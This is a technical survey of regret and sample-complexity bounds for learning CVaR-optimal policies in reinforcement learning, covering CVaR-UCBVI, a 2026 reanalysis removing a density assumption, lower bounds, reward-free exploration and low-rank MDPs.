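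## How small can regret be for the CVaR of an episode's return?

An agent that knows every transition probability can compute the best policy for static CVaR by tracking a budget. A learner without these probabilities has to estimate them as it plays, and it incurs regret when it plans with poor estimates. In 2022 the best known regret bound grew as √(S³AHK)/α. The best known bound now grows as √(SAK/α), and no algorithm can guarantee less regret on every MDP, apart from logarithmic factors. However, the new bound holds only after a very long run.

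*Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Bastani, Ma and colleagues, 2022) gave the first regret bound for CVaR in MDPs. A year later, Wang and colleagues improved it with the CVaR-UCBVI algorithm, whose guarantee depends on the type of exploration bonus, and also proved the lower bound. Chen reanalysed the algorithm in *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI* (2026) and removed an assumption that the sharpest rate had needed.

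The table lists the leading terms without constants or logarithms. The third column evaluates them for a small problem with S = 10, A = 5, H = 10 and α = 0.01.

| Result | Leading term | Ten-state problem | Returns covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | √(S³AHK)/α | 22,400·√K | any |
| CVaR-UCBVI, Hoeffding bonus | √(SAHK)/α | 2,240·√K | any |
| CVaR-UCBVI, Bernstein bonus, general proof of 2023 | √(SAK)/α | 710·√K | any |
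| CVaR-UCBVI, Bernstein bonus, sharper proofs | √(SAK/α) | 71·√K | 2023: density bounded below; 2026: any |
| Lower bound | √(SAK/α) | 71·√K | rewards of 0 or 1 |

From the top row to the fourth, the bound loses a factor of S, then √H, then 1/√α.

### An imaginary state with the maximum reward

Bastani and colleagues apply optimism to the MDP. Before each episode, the learner estimates the transition probabilities from past data, subtracts a margin of error from each, and assigns the removed probability to an imaginary state that gives the maximum reward at every remaining step. It also moves part of each estimated reward distribution up to the maximum, as CVaR-UCB does for the arms of a bandit. Then it plans for CVaR in this imagined MDP. A rarely tried action seems likely to lead to the imaginary state, so the plan tends to include it.

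The proof compares whole return distributions. If F(x) is the probability of a return of at most x, then for returns between 0 and 1

CVaR_α(X) = 1 − ∫₀¹ min( F(x)/α, 1 ) dx.

As with CVaR-UCB, an error of at most η in F therefore changes the CVaR by at most η/α.

Bastani and colleagues' regret bound has an extra factor of S compared with the best bounds for average reward. They attribute √S to the uniform reduction of all transition probabilities and another √S to the bound on the error in the reward distributions. They thought more careful work might remove both.

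### CVaR-UCBVI step by step

Wang and colleagues build CVaR-UCBVI on UCBVI (upper confidence bound value iteration), an algorithm for average reward. UCBVI adds bonuses to the values in the dynamic-programming recursion and does not change the estimated MDP. In CVaR-UCBVI, the learner knows the reward distribution of every state and action, so only the transitions are uncertain. Each episode has four steps.

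1. **Count.** For each state and action, the learner counts the number N of times it has tried that action there, and how often each next state followed. The observed frequencies serve as estimated transition probabilities. The counts pool all steps of an episode, which assumes that the probabilities are the same at every step.
2. **Estimate shortfalls.** Working back from the last step, the learner runs the budget recursion with the estimated probabilities. For every state and budget, it subtracts a bonus from the expected shortfall of each action, chooses the action with the lowest result, and replaces a negative result by 0.
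3. **Choose a threshold.** Let V̂(b) be the estimated shortfall from the starting state with budget b. The learner picks the threshold b̂ that maximises b − V̂(b)/α.
4. **Play.** The learner starts the episode with budget b̂, subtracts each reward from the budget as it arrives, and takes the action chosen in step 2 for the current state and budget.

Subtracting the bonus makes the estimated shortfalls too low with high probability, which makes the estimated CVaR too high. Wang and colleagues call the shortfall estimates pessimistic, although these low estimates make the learner optimistic about its returns.

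The four-plan example shows how a bonus changes a decision. Suppose the gamble leads to a state that gives a reward of 0.5 or to one that gives 0, and the learner doesn't know the odds. After a first reward of 0, the budget is 0.7. The gamble then leaves an average shortfall of 0.4, and the safe action leaves 0.5. The simpler of the two bonuses, the Hoeffding bonus, is √(L/N) with L = ln(HSAK/δ). With three steps, six states, two actions, 10,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, L is about 15.8.

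If the learner has tried the gamble 1,000 times and the safe action 100 times, the bonuses are 0.13 and 0.40. Even if its estimates are exactly right, the adjusted shortfalls are 0.27 for the gamble and 0.10 for the safe action. The learner therefore plays safe in order to learn more about that action. (The last step needs no bonus, because the next state no longer matters.)

The recursion covers every budget between 0 and 1, but this takes no extra samples. The budget changes only when the learner subtracts a reward, and the learner knows the reward distributions, so it can use each observed transition for every budget.

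### From errors in the shortfall to regret

Let W be the true expected shortfall of the policy played, measured below b̂, minus the estimate V̂(b̂). The regret of the episode is at most W/α.

To see this, let b* be the best threshold for the best policy. The estimated shortfalls are too low, so the best achievable CVaR is at most b* − V̂(b*)/α. This is at most b̂ − V̂(b̂)/α, because b̂ maximises the expression. The CVaR of the policy played is a maximum over thresholds, so it is at least b̂ minus 1/α times the policy's true shortfall below b̂. Subtracting this lower bound from the upper bound cancels b̂ and leaves W/α.

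The next step bounds W by the bonuses along the episode:

W ≤ e · (expected sum over the H steps of 2 · bonus + 2HSL/N).

Each step of the recursion contributes the bonus that the learner subtracted and the error from averaging with estimated probabilities. An error grows by a factor of at most 1 + 1/H at each step back toward the start of the episode, so its total growth is at most (1 + 1/H)^H, which is at most e.

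This bound avoids the extra factor of S because the bonus only has to cover the error in one average. Let V* be the lowest achievable expected shortfall. Averaging V* over N observed next states gives an error of about 1/√N, however many states there are, while the errors in all S transition probabilities add up to about √(S/N). The recursion averages V̂ rather than V*, and V̂ depends on the same data, so the proof splits V̂ into V* and the difference V̂ − V*. This difference shrinks as the learner improves, and the term 2HSL/N covers the error it adds.

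In K episodes, the learner makes HK moves spread over SA pairs of state and action. The terms 1/√N then add up to about √(SAHK), and the terms 1/N add up to about SA ln K. With the Hoeffding bonus, Wang and colleagues obtain, with probability at least 1 − δ,

CVaR regret ≤ (4e/α)·√(SAHK)·L + (10e/α)·S²AH·L².

### How the law of total variance removes √H

The Hoeffding bonus allows for the next shortfall to vary over the whole range from 0 to 1 at every step, but this can't happen at all H steps of the same episode. The expected final shortfall changes with each new state and reward until it equals the actual shortfall. By the law of total variance, the variances of these changes, averaged over the possible paths, add up to the variance of the final shortfall, which is at most 1 however long the episode is.

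In the four-plan example with b = 0.7, the best plan has an expected shortfall of 0.2 at the start. The first reward changes this to 0.4 or 0, with a variance of 0.04. In the half of episodes where the first reward is 0, the gamble then changes the expected shortfall from 0.4 to 0.7 or 0.2, with a variance of 0.06, which adds 0.03 on average. The final shortfall is 0.7, 0.2 or 0 with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and its variance is 0.04 + 0.03 = 0.07.

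The Bernstein bonus takes advantage of this. Its main part is √(2vL/N), where v is the variance of the next estimated shortfall under the estimated transition probabilities. It also contains the term L/N for rare events, as in Bernstein-UCB, and a correction for errors in v. The learner computes the correction by running a second recursion, which adds the bonus to get an upper estimate of the shortfall. For the gamble after 1,000 tries, the main part and L/N add up to 0.06, about half the Hoeffding bonus.

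By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of √(v/N) over all moves is at most √(∑1/N) · √(∑v). The sum of 1/N is about SA ln K. The law of total variance limits the sum of v to about K, whereas a variance of 1 at every step would give HK. This lowers the leading term of the regret from √(SAHK)/α to √(SAK)/α. Replacing estimated variances by true ones adds terms of order SAH·K^(1/4)/α and S²AH/α.

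### A tree of states that acts as a bandit

Wang and colleagues base their lower bound on an MDP whose states form a tree. Each action leads with certainty to a different branch, and the only reward comes at the last step. The learner chooses one of A^H action sequences in each episode, and trying one gives no information about the others, so the MDP is a bandit with A^H arms.

The tree has S = 1 + A + … + A^(H−1) states, so A^H − 1 equals S(A − 1). Substituting this number into the lower bound for bandits gives, for any α below 1/2,

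expected regret ≥ √( S(A − 1)K/α ) / (24e).

H doesn't appear in the bound because the return lies between 0 and 1 however long the episode is. As in the bandit case, the proof needs K to be at least of order S(A − 1)/α, which is stronger than the printed condition.

The construction doesn't quite match the setting of the upper bounds. With five actions and ten steps, the tree has 2.4 million states, so the theorem as stated does not cover the ten-state problem. The best arm in the tree also depends on unknown reward probabilities, whereas CVaR-UCBVI assumes that the learner knows all reward distributions.

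Replacing each random reward with a random move to one of two extra states fixes both. The first gives a reward of 1 and then leads to the second, which gives no reward and lasts until the episode ends. The difficulty now lies in the transitions. The tree doesn't have to be complete either, since any tree with n decision states has n(A − 1) + 1 exits. With ten states and five actions, there are eight decision states and 33 exits, and an episode needs only four steps. At α = 0.01 and a million episodes, the bound for a 33-armed bandit gives a regret of at least about 870.

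### Where the factor 1/√α was lost

The general 2023 proof for the Bernstein bonus left a gap of 1/√α between the upper and lower bounds, a factor of ten at α = 0.01. The gap comes from the step that bounds the variance of an episode's final shortfall. If that variance were at most α in every episode, the variances would add up to at most αK instead of K, and the leading term would be √(SA·αK)/α = √(SAK/α).

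The bandit proof uses the shortfall below an arm's true α-quantile, whose variance is at most α. CVaR-UCBVI instead uses the shortfall below b̂, which is computed from estimates and may be far from the quantile of the policy it plays. Wang and colleagues bound the variance by the probability that the return is at most b̂, and without further assumptions their only bound on this probability is 1.

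To keep b̂ close to the quantile, they add an assumption. Under every policy and starting budget, the return must have a continuous distribution whose density is at least some p_min > 0. The second derivative of the CVaR objective b − E[(b − X)⁺]/α is minus the density at b divided by α, so the assumption gives the objective a definite curvature. A threshold that nearly maximises it must then be near the quantile q:

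(b̂ − q)² ≤ 2W/p_min.

The variance of the final shortfall is therefore at most 2α + 4W/p_min. The errors W add up to only about √(SAHK) over all K episodes, so the 4W/p_min part affects only lower-order terms. The regret becomes 12e·√(SAK/α)·L plus terms of order (SAH·K^(1/4) + S²AH)/(α√p_min).

The assumption excludes every MDP with a finite set of possible returns, such as a game scored in whole points. It also excludes the tree MDPs used in the lower bound, whose returns are 0 or 1. In 2023, the matching upper and lower bounds therefore applied to different problems.

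The assumption also limits how high any policy's CVaR can be, which the paper doesn't discuss. If the density of every policy's return is at least p_min everywhere between 0 and 1, every policy has an α-quantile of at most α/p_min and a CVaR of at most α/(2p_min). With α = 0.01 and p_min = 0.1, no policy can have a CVaR above 0.05. The assumption therefore rules out any MDP with a reliably safe policy, such as one that never returns less than 0.5.

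Wang and colleagues defend this condition by arguing that nobody can locate a quantile without one like it. For example, the median of a fair coin that pays 0 or 1 is 0 by the usual definition, but the median of a sample is equally likely to be 0 or 1, however large the sample. They leave open whether a proof could avoid locating the quantile.

### Comparing the threshold with zero

Chen's proof doesn't locate it. The algorithm and most of the analysis stay the same, and the new part is a short argument about the mean shortfall below b̂.

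The threshold b = 0 is always available in step 3. Rewards are never negative, so no return falls short of 0, and the true shortfall there is 0. The estimate V̂(0) lies between 0 and the true value, so it is 0 too, and the objective b − V̂(b)/α equals 0 at b = 0. Since b̂ maximises the objective, its value at b̂ is at least 0. This means that

V̂(b̂) ≤ α·b̂ ≤ α.

The true mean shortfall below b̂ is the estimate plus the error W, so it is at most α + W. The final shortfall Y lies between 0 and 1, so Y² ≤ Y, and the variance of Y is at most its mean. The variance is therefore at most α + W. This bound previously required the density assumption, but it now holds without that assumption and does not involve p_min.

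The proof works for distributions with point masses because it bounds the variance by the mean shortfall instead of by the probability that the return is at most the threshold. Suppose a return is 0 with probability 0.05 and 1 otherwise, and the threshold is 1. The return is always at most 1, so the old bound on the variance is 1, while the mean shortfall is 0.05 and the variance is 0.0475. Chen gives an example in which the quantile does not help. If a return is 0 with probability α and 1 otherwise, the CVaR objective is 0 for every b between 0 and 1, so any of these thresholds may be chosen. Even at b = 1, the variance of the shortfall is only α(1 − α).

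The result appears in a single-author preprint from August 2026 that seems to have no published review or rebuttal yet. The new argument is easy to check and appears correct. The remaining inequalities come from the appendix of Wang and colleagues' paper, so any error there would also affect this result.

One lemma in that appendix contains a small error. It sums 1/N as if the counts rose after every move, but the algorithm updates them only between episodes, and a learner may visit the same state several times in one episode. Treating the first H or so visits to each state-action pair separately fixes the lemma. This only changes the constants and adds terms of order SAH/α, so the rate stays the same.

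Chen also applies the comparison with b = 0 to a later algorithm by Wang and other co-authors, which reduces CVaR learning to average-reward learning. The sharp CVaR bound for that algorithm relied on a similar density assumption, and the comparison removes the need for it.

### How many episodes the sharp rate needs

Chen's full bound, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ, is

CVaR regret ≤ 25L·√(SAK/α) + (300/α)·SAH·K^(1/4)·L² + (400/α)·S²AH·L³.

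The last two terms still contain 1/α. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the leading term exceeds the K^(1/4) term when K is at least S²A²H⁴/α², and the last term when K is at least S³AH²/α. In the ten-state problem, these thresholds are 2.5×10¹¹ and 5×10⁷ episodes. At a thousand episodes per second, reaching the larger one would take about eight years. With the printed constants and logarithms and δ = 0.05, that threshold rises to about 8×10²² episodes.

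Part of the delay comes from rounding in the proof. The K^(1/4) terms have factors of (SAH)^(3/4) and S·A^(3/4)·H^(1/4), and Wang and colleagues round both up to SAH. Without the rounding, the condition on K becomes SAH³/α², which is 5×10⁸ in the example.

The dependence on 1/α² is harder to avoid with this method. The variance bound α + W is useful only when W is small compared with α. The errors W add up to about √(SAHK), so their average falls below α only after about SAH/α² episodes, or five million here.

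In bandits, the leading term for Bernstein-UCB dominates much sooner, after about A/α rounds, up to logarithms. The lower bound for the ten-state problem applies from about 3,200 episodes, but the correct rate is still unknown from there up to several hundred million episodes. If α shrinks as K grows, the leading term may never dominate, and Chen claims optimality only for that term.

As in the bandit case, a bound is informative only once it falls below K. The next table shows when each full bound does so in the ten-state problem with δ = 0.05.

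| Bound | Leading term | Episodes until the bound is below K |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | √(S³AHK)/α | 1.5×10¹² |
| CVaR-UCBVI, Hoeffding bonus | √(SAHK)/α | 8×10¹¹ |
| CVaR-UCBVI, Bernstein bonus, general proof of 2023 | √(SAK)/α | 4×10¹³ |
| CVaR-UCBVI, Bernstein bonus, Chen | √(SAK/α) | 10¹⁴ |

This order is nearly the reverse of the order by rate. Chen's bound becomes smaller than the Hoeffding-bonus bound only after about 10¹⁸ episodes. These figures come from the proofs, and the regret in an actual run may be far smaller. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Chen tested CVaR-UCBVI in experiments, so there are no measurements to compare them with.

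### Known rewards and a grid of budgets

Chen's theorem keeps the other assumptions of the 2023 analysis. The MDP must be tabular, with few enough states and actions for the learner to count visits to each state-action pair. Larger problems need function approximation, where the learner generalises from one state to others. The return must lie between 0 and 1, and rewards must not be negative. If a task gives a reward of up to 1 at every step, its return can reach H, so its rewards must be divided by H to fit the theorem. The regret bound in the original units is then H times larger.

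The learner must also know the reward distributions, whereas Bastani and colleagues estimate them from data. If it doesn't know them, it can include the last reward in the state, which turns unknown rewards into unknown transitions. But with ten possible reward values, this could multiply the number of states by ten and the leading term by about three.

The exact algorithm can't be run on a computer because it has to run the recursion for every budget between 0 and 1, and there are infinitely many. Wang and colleagues therefore round each reward up to a multiple of a small number η, which keeps all budgets on a grid. Rounding up never lowers a return, so the learner stays optimistic. The running time is of order S²AHK/η².

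The rounded returns are discrete, so they violate the density assumption. Wang and colleagues therefore had to make that assumption about the unrounded returns, which added an extra term. Chen's argument applies directly to the rounded problem because the grid contains b = 0.

Both papers show that rounding adds at most KHη/α to the regret. Wang and colleagues choose η = 1/√K, which makes this bound H√K/α. It grows with K as fast as the leading term and is 14 times as large in the ten-state problem, although they describe the extra regret as lower-order.

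The factor of 1/α is unnecessary. Rounding changes an episode's return by at most Hη, and CVaR falls by at most c when no outcome falls by more than c, so the extra regret over K episodes is at most KHη. With η = 1/√K this is H√K, about a seventh of the leading term in the ten-state problem. The running time is then of order S²AHK², about 5×10¹⁵ operations for a million episodes.

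## How many samples produce one good policy?

A regret bound limits the total loss over K episodes, but someone who trains an agent usually wants a single policy. The last policy played may be a poor choice, because a low total loss allows a few bad episodes anywhere in the run. Wang and colleagues suggest the uniform mixture of all the policies played, but this works for CVaR only if the learner draws one policy from the mixture and keeps it.

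### From low regret to one policy

Suppose a bandit has two arms. One always gives a reward of 0.5, and the other gives 0 with probability α/2 and 1 otherwise. In the worst fraction α of the second arm's outcomes, half are 0 and half are 1, so both arms have a CVaR of 0.5. A learner that alternates between them therefore has zero regret.

If the learner tosses a fair coin before every pull to choose the arm, the result is 0 with probability α/4, 0.5 with probability 1/2 and 1 otherwise. For any α up to 2/3, the worst fraction α of results is one quarter zeros and three quarters 0.5, so the CVaR is 0.375. This is 0.125 worse than either arm, although the learner never played a suboptimal one.

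The loss comes from the threshold formula. The best threshold is 0.5 for the first arm and 1 for the second, but the mixture must use one threshold for both. For a fixed threshold, the formula is linear in the distribution. CVaR is the maximum over thresholds, and a maximum of linear functions is convex, so the CVaR of a mixture is at most the average of the CVaRs, and usually less.

Mixing the arms in unequal proportions can also lower the CVaR. With α = 0.01, suppose the learner plays the constant arm in only 1% of rounds and the other arm in the rest. Zeros then make up 0.495% of all outcomes, and payments of 0.5 fill the rest of the worst 1%, so the CVaR is about 0.25. The few pulls of the safe arm halve the CVaR because their payments displace ones from the tail.

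If the learner instead keeps one randomly drawn policy, that policy's average gap is R/K, where R is the regret. By Markov's inequality, the probability that its gap exceeds ε is at most R/(Kε), so the learner needs R ≤ δεK. If the regret is of order √(SAK/α), this gives

K of order SA / (αε²δ²).

For this to work, the learner must also keep the policy's starting budget, because the same rule takes different actions with a different budget. The guarantee covers the policy's CVaR once the draw is known. Before the draw, the CVaR of the whole procedure is still that of the mixture.

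The factor 1/δ² is 400 at δ = 0.05, but a short test phase removes most of it. By Markov's inequality again, each drawn policy has a gap of at most twice the average with probability at least 1/2. If the learner draws six policies, the chance that all six gaps exceed this bound is at most 1/64. The learner then tests each policy and keeps the one with the highest empirical CVaR. Each test takes on the order of 1/(αε²) episodes, with no factor of S or A, because the test only estimates the CVaR of one fixed policy.

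The theorems as printed require far more episodes than these rates suggest. For the previous section's problem with ten states, five actions and ten steps, with α = 0.01 and a target of ε = 0.1, the regret bound for CVaR-UCBVI with the Hoeffding bonus guarantees an average gap of 0.025 after about 2×10¹⁵ episodes. Testing six candidates to within 0.025 takes about ten million episodes each, which is negligible by comparison.

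### Borrowing methods for average reward

A learner that only wants a good policy can also reuse algorithms for average reward, because tracking a budget turns CVaR into an average-reward problem for each threshold. The later algorithm by Wang and other co-authors, published in 2025, makes this a general reduction. It covers a family of objectives called optimised certainty equivalents, which have the form

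max over b of { b + E[u(X − b)] }

for a concave function u. Setting u(x) = x gives the mean, and setting u(x) to minus the shortfall of x below 0, divided by α, gives CVaR.

The reduction runs an optimistic average-reward algorithm on the extended states. Before each episode, it picks the starting budget with the highest optimistic value. The argument that bounded an episode's CVaR regret by W/α applies to any such algorithm, so the CVaR regret is at most 1/α times the regret for the average shortfall.

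The reduction turns an average-reward learner that needs SA/ε² episodes into a CVaR learner that needs SA/(α²ε²). It squares 1/α because it treats the shortfall as if it could be anything between 0 and 1, although with a good threshold the shortfall is rarely above zero. Chen's comparison with b = 0 recovers the lost factor in the leading term of the regret, but not in the lower-order terms.

### Sampling from a simulator

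With a simulator, the learner doesn't need to explore. Chávez and Li analyse the most direct method, in which the learner draws n next states for every state, action and stage and uses them to estimate all transition probabilities. It then solves the budget recursion in the estimated model and outputs the resulting policy. Their episodes have T stages, each stage has a cost between 0 and 1, and the transition probabilities may change from stage to stage.

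For CVaR, n must be of order T³/(α²ε²), up to logarithms. The total is

SA·T⁴ / (α²ε²)

transitions, where ε is measured in units of total cost. At α = 1, this matches the best possible rate for average cost. Estimating the CVaR of a given policy takes fewer samples, SA·T³/(α²ε²) in total, provided that the policy's action probabilities change gradually with the accumulated cost.

The extra factor of T appears because the learner uses the same samples to estimate the model and to choose its policy. For a policy fixed in advance, the errors at different stages are independent enough to partly cancel. But a policy chosen from the samples may favour actions that look better in them than they really are, so the proof adds up a separate error bound for every stage.

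The condition on gradual change causes a second difficulty because the best policy may switch abruptly between actions at a certain accumulated cost. Chávez and Li replace this policy with a randomised one that shifts its probabilities smoothly and is nearly as good. How fast the probabilities shift affects the number of samples only through logarithms.

The factor 1/α² comes from the variance. After the change of variables that turns CVaR into an average, one unit of cost can change the penalty by up to 1/α, so the proof bounds the variance of an episode's total penalty by (T/α)². This bound is far too large at a good threshold, where shortfalls are rare. Chen's comparison would probably carry over to the simulator and reduce 1/α² to 1/α in the leading term, but Chávez and Li do not use it.

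The same paper covers stochastic optimal control, where states and actions are continuous and the next state is a known function of the state, the action and some random noise. The learner samples only the noise. It can use each noise sample to compute the outcome for every state and action, so the bound does not depend on S or A. For CVaR, the total is of order T⁵(d_S + d_A)/(α²ε²), where d_S and d_A are the dimensions of the state and action spaces.

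Chávez and Li also give a bound for an adversary with more freedom in the dual definition. If it can change the distribution by up to a fixed KL divergence, as for entropic value-at-risk, their bound grows exponentially in T/ε. They note that even for a single stage, the dependence on ε can't be improved in general, because this adversary can make extremely unlikely events matter. For example, at α = 0.1 a disaster with a probability of about four in a trillion lowers the entropic value-at-risk by 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. The same disaster lowers the CVaR by less than one ten-billionth, because CVaR's adversary can make an event at most ten times as likely.

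### Exploring before the rewards are known

In reward-free exploration, the learner explores without seeing any rewards. It then receives a reward function and must produce a good policy for it from the data it has already collected. This suits cases where designers expect to revise the rewards but collecting new data each time is impractical. *Risk-Sensitive Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (Ni, Liu and Lai, 2024) extends the idea from average reward to static CVaR. Each step gives a reward between 0 and 1, so the return over H steps can be as high as H.

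Their algorithm, CVaR-RF-UCRL, keeps an upper bound E on the error of its estimates for each state, action and step. After n visits, this bound is

E_h(s, a) = H√(2β/n) + average over next states of the largest E_{h+1},

capped at H. Here β is a confidence factor that grows in proportion to S, up to logarithms, and the average uses the estimated transition probabilities. In each episode the learner takes the action with the largest E at every step, so it heads for whatever it knows least about. It stops when the error bound at the start of an episode is at most εα/3.

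The tail level α affects exploration only through this stopping rule. With a smaller α, the learner explores in the same way but for longer, so data collected for one tail level can also be used for any larger one. The learner can also reuse the same data to plan for any number of reward functions.

The number of episodes is at most of order S²AH⁴/(α²ε²), up to logarithms. The extra factor of S arises because the learner doesn't know the rewards. To handle every reward function, it needs accurate estimates of all S transition probabilities, not just of one average over the next states.

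Ni and colleagues also prove that any reward-free algorithm needs at least order S²AH²/(αε²) episodes. The proof turns an average-reward problem into a CVaR problem by adding a starting state that leads to the original problem with probability α and otherwise to a state that gives the maximum reward at every step. The worst fraction α of episodes are then the ones that reach the original problem, so the CVaR in the new problem equals the average return in the old one. Because the learner reaches the original problem in only a fraction α of episodes on average, CVaR requires N/α episodes if average reward requires N.

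The construction works even when the rewards are known, so it shows that a factor of 1/α is unavoidable whenever a learner can't choose where its episodes begin. At α = 0.01, a CVaR learner may be no better off than an average-reward learner that plays only one episode in a hundred.

A simulator removes this obstacle because the learner can sample the original problem directly. The factor 1/α is still unavoidable on some problems. In the two-arm example used for the bandit lower bound, the unknown quantity is the probability of the rare failure. A simulator only provides more draws of the same kind, so telling the two arms apart still takes about 1/(αΔ²) draws.

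Ni and colleagues tested their algorithm on a 21-by-21 grid. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.95 and in one of the other three otherwise. An episode lasts 20 steps. The algorithm collected 30,000 transitions without rewards and then planned for two reward functions. The first gives 1 on a single square and 0 elsewhere. The second gives 0.5 on most squares, 1 on the target and 0 on a strip near the start.

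| Rewards | Tail level α | CVaR with true probabilities | CVaR with estimated probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single target | 0.05 | 4.308 | 4.258 |
| Single target | 0.95 | 4.960 | 4.954 |
| Target and zero strip | 0.05 | 1.852 | 1.829 |
| Target and zero strip | 0.95 | 1.993 | 1.990 |

All four differences are below the target accuracy of 0.1, and maps of the visited squares look alike for the two plans. However, the experiment is a weak test of the theorem. The learner used the equivalent of 1,500 episodes, whereas the bound without constants or logarithms is about 5×10¹⁵ for this grid at α = 0.05. The data were enough because the grid is nearly deterministic, which the worst-case bound can't reflect.

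The values for the second reward function also don't fit its description. An agent that keeps away from the zero strip for 20 steps collects a total reward of at least 10, so a value of about 2 can't be the CVaR of the total reward as described. The agreement between the two columns may still be real, but the scale of the errors is unclear.

### State spaces too large to count

All of these bounds contain S, so they are useless when an agent sees camera images or text and almost never meets the same state twice. Zhao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Efficient CVaR RL in Low-Rank MDPs*, replace S with a measure of how complicated the transitions are. They assume that the probability of moving from state s to state s′ under action a is an inner product,

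P(s′ | s, a) = ψ(s′) · φ(s, a),

of two vectors of length d. Neither ψ nor φ is known, but both belong to a given class of candidate functions. A robot might see millions of different images that all show one of ten underlying situations. If the next image depends only on the situation and the action, d can be as small as ten.

The algorithm, ELA, has to learn this representation while it explores. In each iteration it collects H episodes. In each episode it follows its current policy up to a certain step, then takes random actions for one or two steps so that it also learns about actions the policy avoids. It fits ψ and φ to all the transitions seen so far by maximum likelihood. The exploration bonus for a state and action depends on how much the fitted φ(s, a) differs from the fitted φ of the state-action pairs in the data. ELA then plans over states and budgets in the fitted model to get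 its next policy and starting budget.

At the end ELA returns one policy and its budget, drawn uniformly from all iterations, which is the conversion that works for CVaR. The number of episodes is at most of order

H⁷A²d⁴·ln(|F|/δ) / (α²ε²),

where |F| is the number of candidate models. S doesn't appear, so the state space can be infinite. Zhao and colleagues state that the returned policy is within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. A single random draw seems to give this only on average, so the high-probability version needs either the factor from Markov's inequality or a test phase like the one above.

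Planning is a separate difficulty, because even with a grid of budgets the algorithm can't run the recursion over infinitely many states. Zhao and colleagues' second algorithm, ELLA, plans without further real episodes by simulating episodes in the fitted model and fitting the shortfall with least squares. Apart from the likelihood fits, the computing time is of order H¹⁹A³d¹²/(υ¹⁰α⁶ε⁶), where υ is the spacing between possible rewards. With H = 10, A = 5, d = 10, υ = 0.1, α = 0.01 and ε = 1, that is about 10⁵⁵ operations. The algorithm is efficient in theory because its running time is polynomial, but nobody could run it with these settings.

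### The gap between 1/α and 1/α²

The bounds are stated for returns on different scales. An error of ε when returns can reach H is equivalent to an error of ε/H when returns lie between 0 and 1, so converting to the smaller scale removes a factor of H² from each bound stated on the larger one. The last column of the table gives the converted bounds for the ten-state problem with α = 0.01, ε = 0.1 and, for low-rank MDPs, d = 10, ignoring constants and logarithms.

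| Setting | Bound as stated | One sample | Returns between 0 and 1 | Ten-state problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low regret, one policy kept (Chen's leading term) | SA/(αε²) | episode | SA/(αε²) | 5×10⁵ |
| Simulator, Chávez and Li | SA·T⁴/(α²ε²) | transition | SA·T²/(α²ε²) | 5×10⁹ |
| Reward-free, Ni and colleagues | S²AH⁴/(α²ε²) | episode | S²AH²/(α²ε²) | 5×10¹⁰ |
| Reward-free, lower bound | S²AH²/(αε²) | episode | S²A/(αε²) | 5×10⁶ |
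| Low-rank, Zhao and colleagues | H⁷A²d⁴/(α²ε²) | episode | H⁵A²d⁴/(α²ε²) | 2.5×10¹⁶ |

CVaR-UCBVI assumes that the reward distributions are known and that the transition probabilities are the same at every step, while the other three methods in the table allow the transition probabilities to change. The simulator bound is in transitions, and each episode here has ten, so it amounts to 5×10⁸ episodes of data.

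The first row is the only upper bound that grows as 1/α, but its theorem doesn't guarantee the number shown at ε = 0.1. The lower-order terms of the regret still dominate there, and including them raises the requirement to about 4×10⁷ episodes. The leading term dominates only when ε is below roughly 0.00014. At any accuracy a practitioner is likely to want, a small α therefore raises even the best upper bound by more than it raises the lower bound.

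For the other settings, the gap is a factor of 1/α, or a hundredfold at α = 0.01, because the proofs don't use the fact that returns rarely fall below a good threshold. Ni and colleagues expect that Bernstein's inequality could narrow their gap, at least if returns have continuous distributions. Zhao and colleagues guess that the true rate for low-rank MDPs may be as low as HAd/(αε²), which would make their bound loose in every quantity except ε. They note that lower bounds for low-rank MDPs are recent even for average reward.

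### Training without a sample bound

The methods used on large problems have no such bounds. *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative* (Keramati, Dann and colleagues, 2020) extends the idea behind CVaR-UCB to decision processes. Its agent estimates the whole distribution of the return from each state, an approach called distributional reinforcement learning. To encourage exploration, the agent shifts part of each estimated distribution to the highest possible return, as CVaR-UCB does for arms.

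The paper shows that this update is optimistic and that it converges for a fixed policy when there are few enough states to count. Neither result gives an upper bound on the number of episodes needed. In simulated environments, some with continuous states, the agent found policies with a high CVaR faster than the comparison methods did. Wang and colleagues point out that the agent aims to find such a policy, not to limit losses while it learns.

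Another family of methods repeatedly adjusts a policy's parameters along the gradient of its CVaR to raise it. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor derived this gradient in 2015 in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* and showed that following it eventually leads to a local optimum. Each update runs a batch of episodes and uses only the worst fraction α. It makes the actions taken in each of these episodes less likely, in proportion to how far the episode's return falls below the α-quantile. At α = 0.01, a batch must contain 5,000 episodes to provide 50 that the update can use.

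A local optimum can be a poor one. Suppose an agent in a maze receives a return of 1 if it reaches the exit and 0 otherwise, and succeeds in 10% of episodes. With α = 0.05 and a batch of 1,000 episodes, the 50 worst returns are all 0, so the quantile is also 0. No return falls below the quantile, so the update is zero and the agent learns nothing from its 100 successes.

A larger batch wouldn't help, because the objective is flat until the agent succeeds 95% of the time. If the agent succeeds with probability p, its CVaR is 0 for every p up to 0.95 and 1 − (1 − p)/0.05 above that, whereas its average return rises with every increase in p.

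Greenberg, Chow and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this kind of barrier arises under certain conditions and propose two remedies. The first is to begin training at a tail level near 1, where almost all episodes count, and lower it gradually to the target. In the maze, when the agent fails 90% of the time, an update at tail level 0.95 still responds to successes. The schedule works as long as the tail level stays above the failure rate, so lowering it too quickly returns the agent to the flat region.

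The second remedy applies when the designer controls the conditions of an episode, such as the weather in a driving simulator. The method learns which conditions lead to low returns and samples them more often. The agent can then practise in bad conditions while still learning from the episodes in which it copes with them. In experiments on maze navigation, driving and allocating computing resources, the combined method had better tail performance than standard CVaR gradients, which failed completely in some scenarios.

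In problems like the one behind Ni and colleagues' lower bound, a designer who sets the first step of each episode can avoid needing 1/α times as many samples. The first step is otherwise random and rarely leads to the part the learner needs to learn, so most episodes are wasted. Setting the first step doesn't help when the rare event happens during the episode and nobody controls it.

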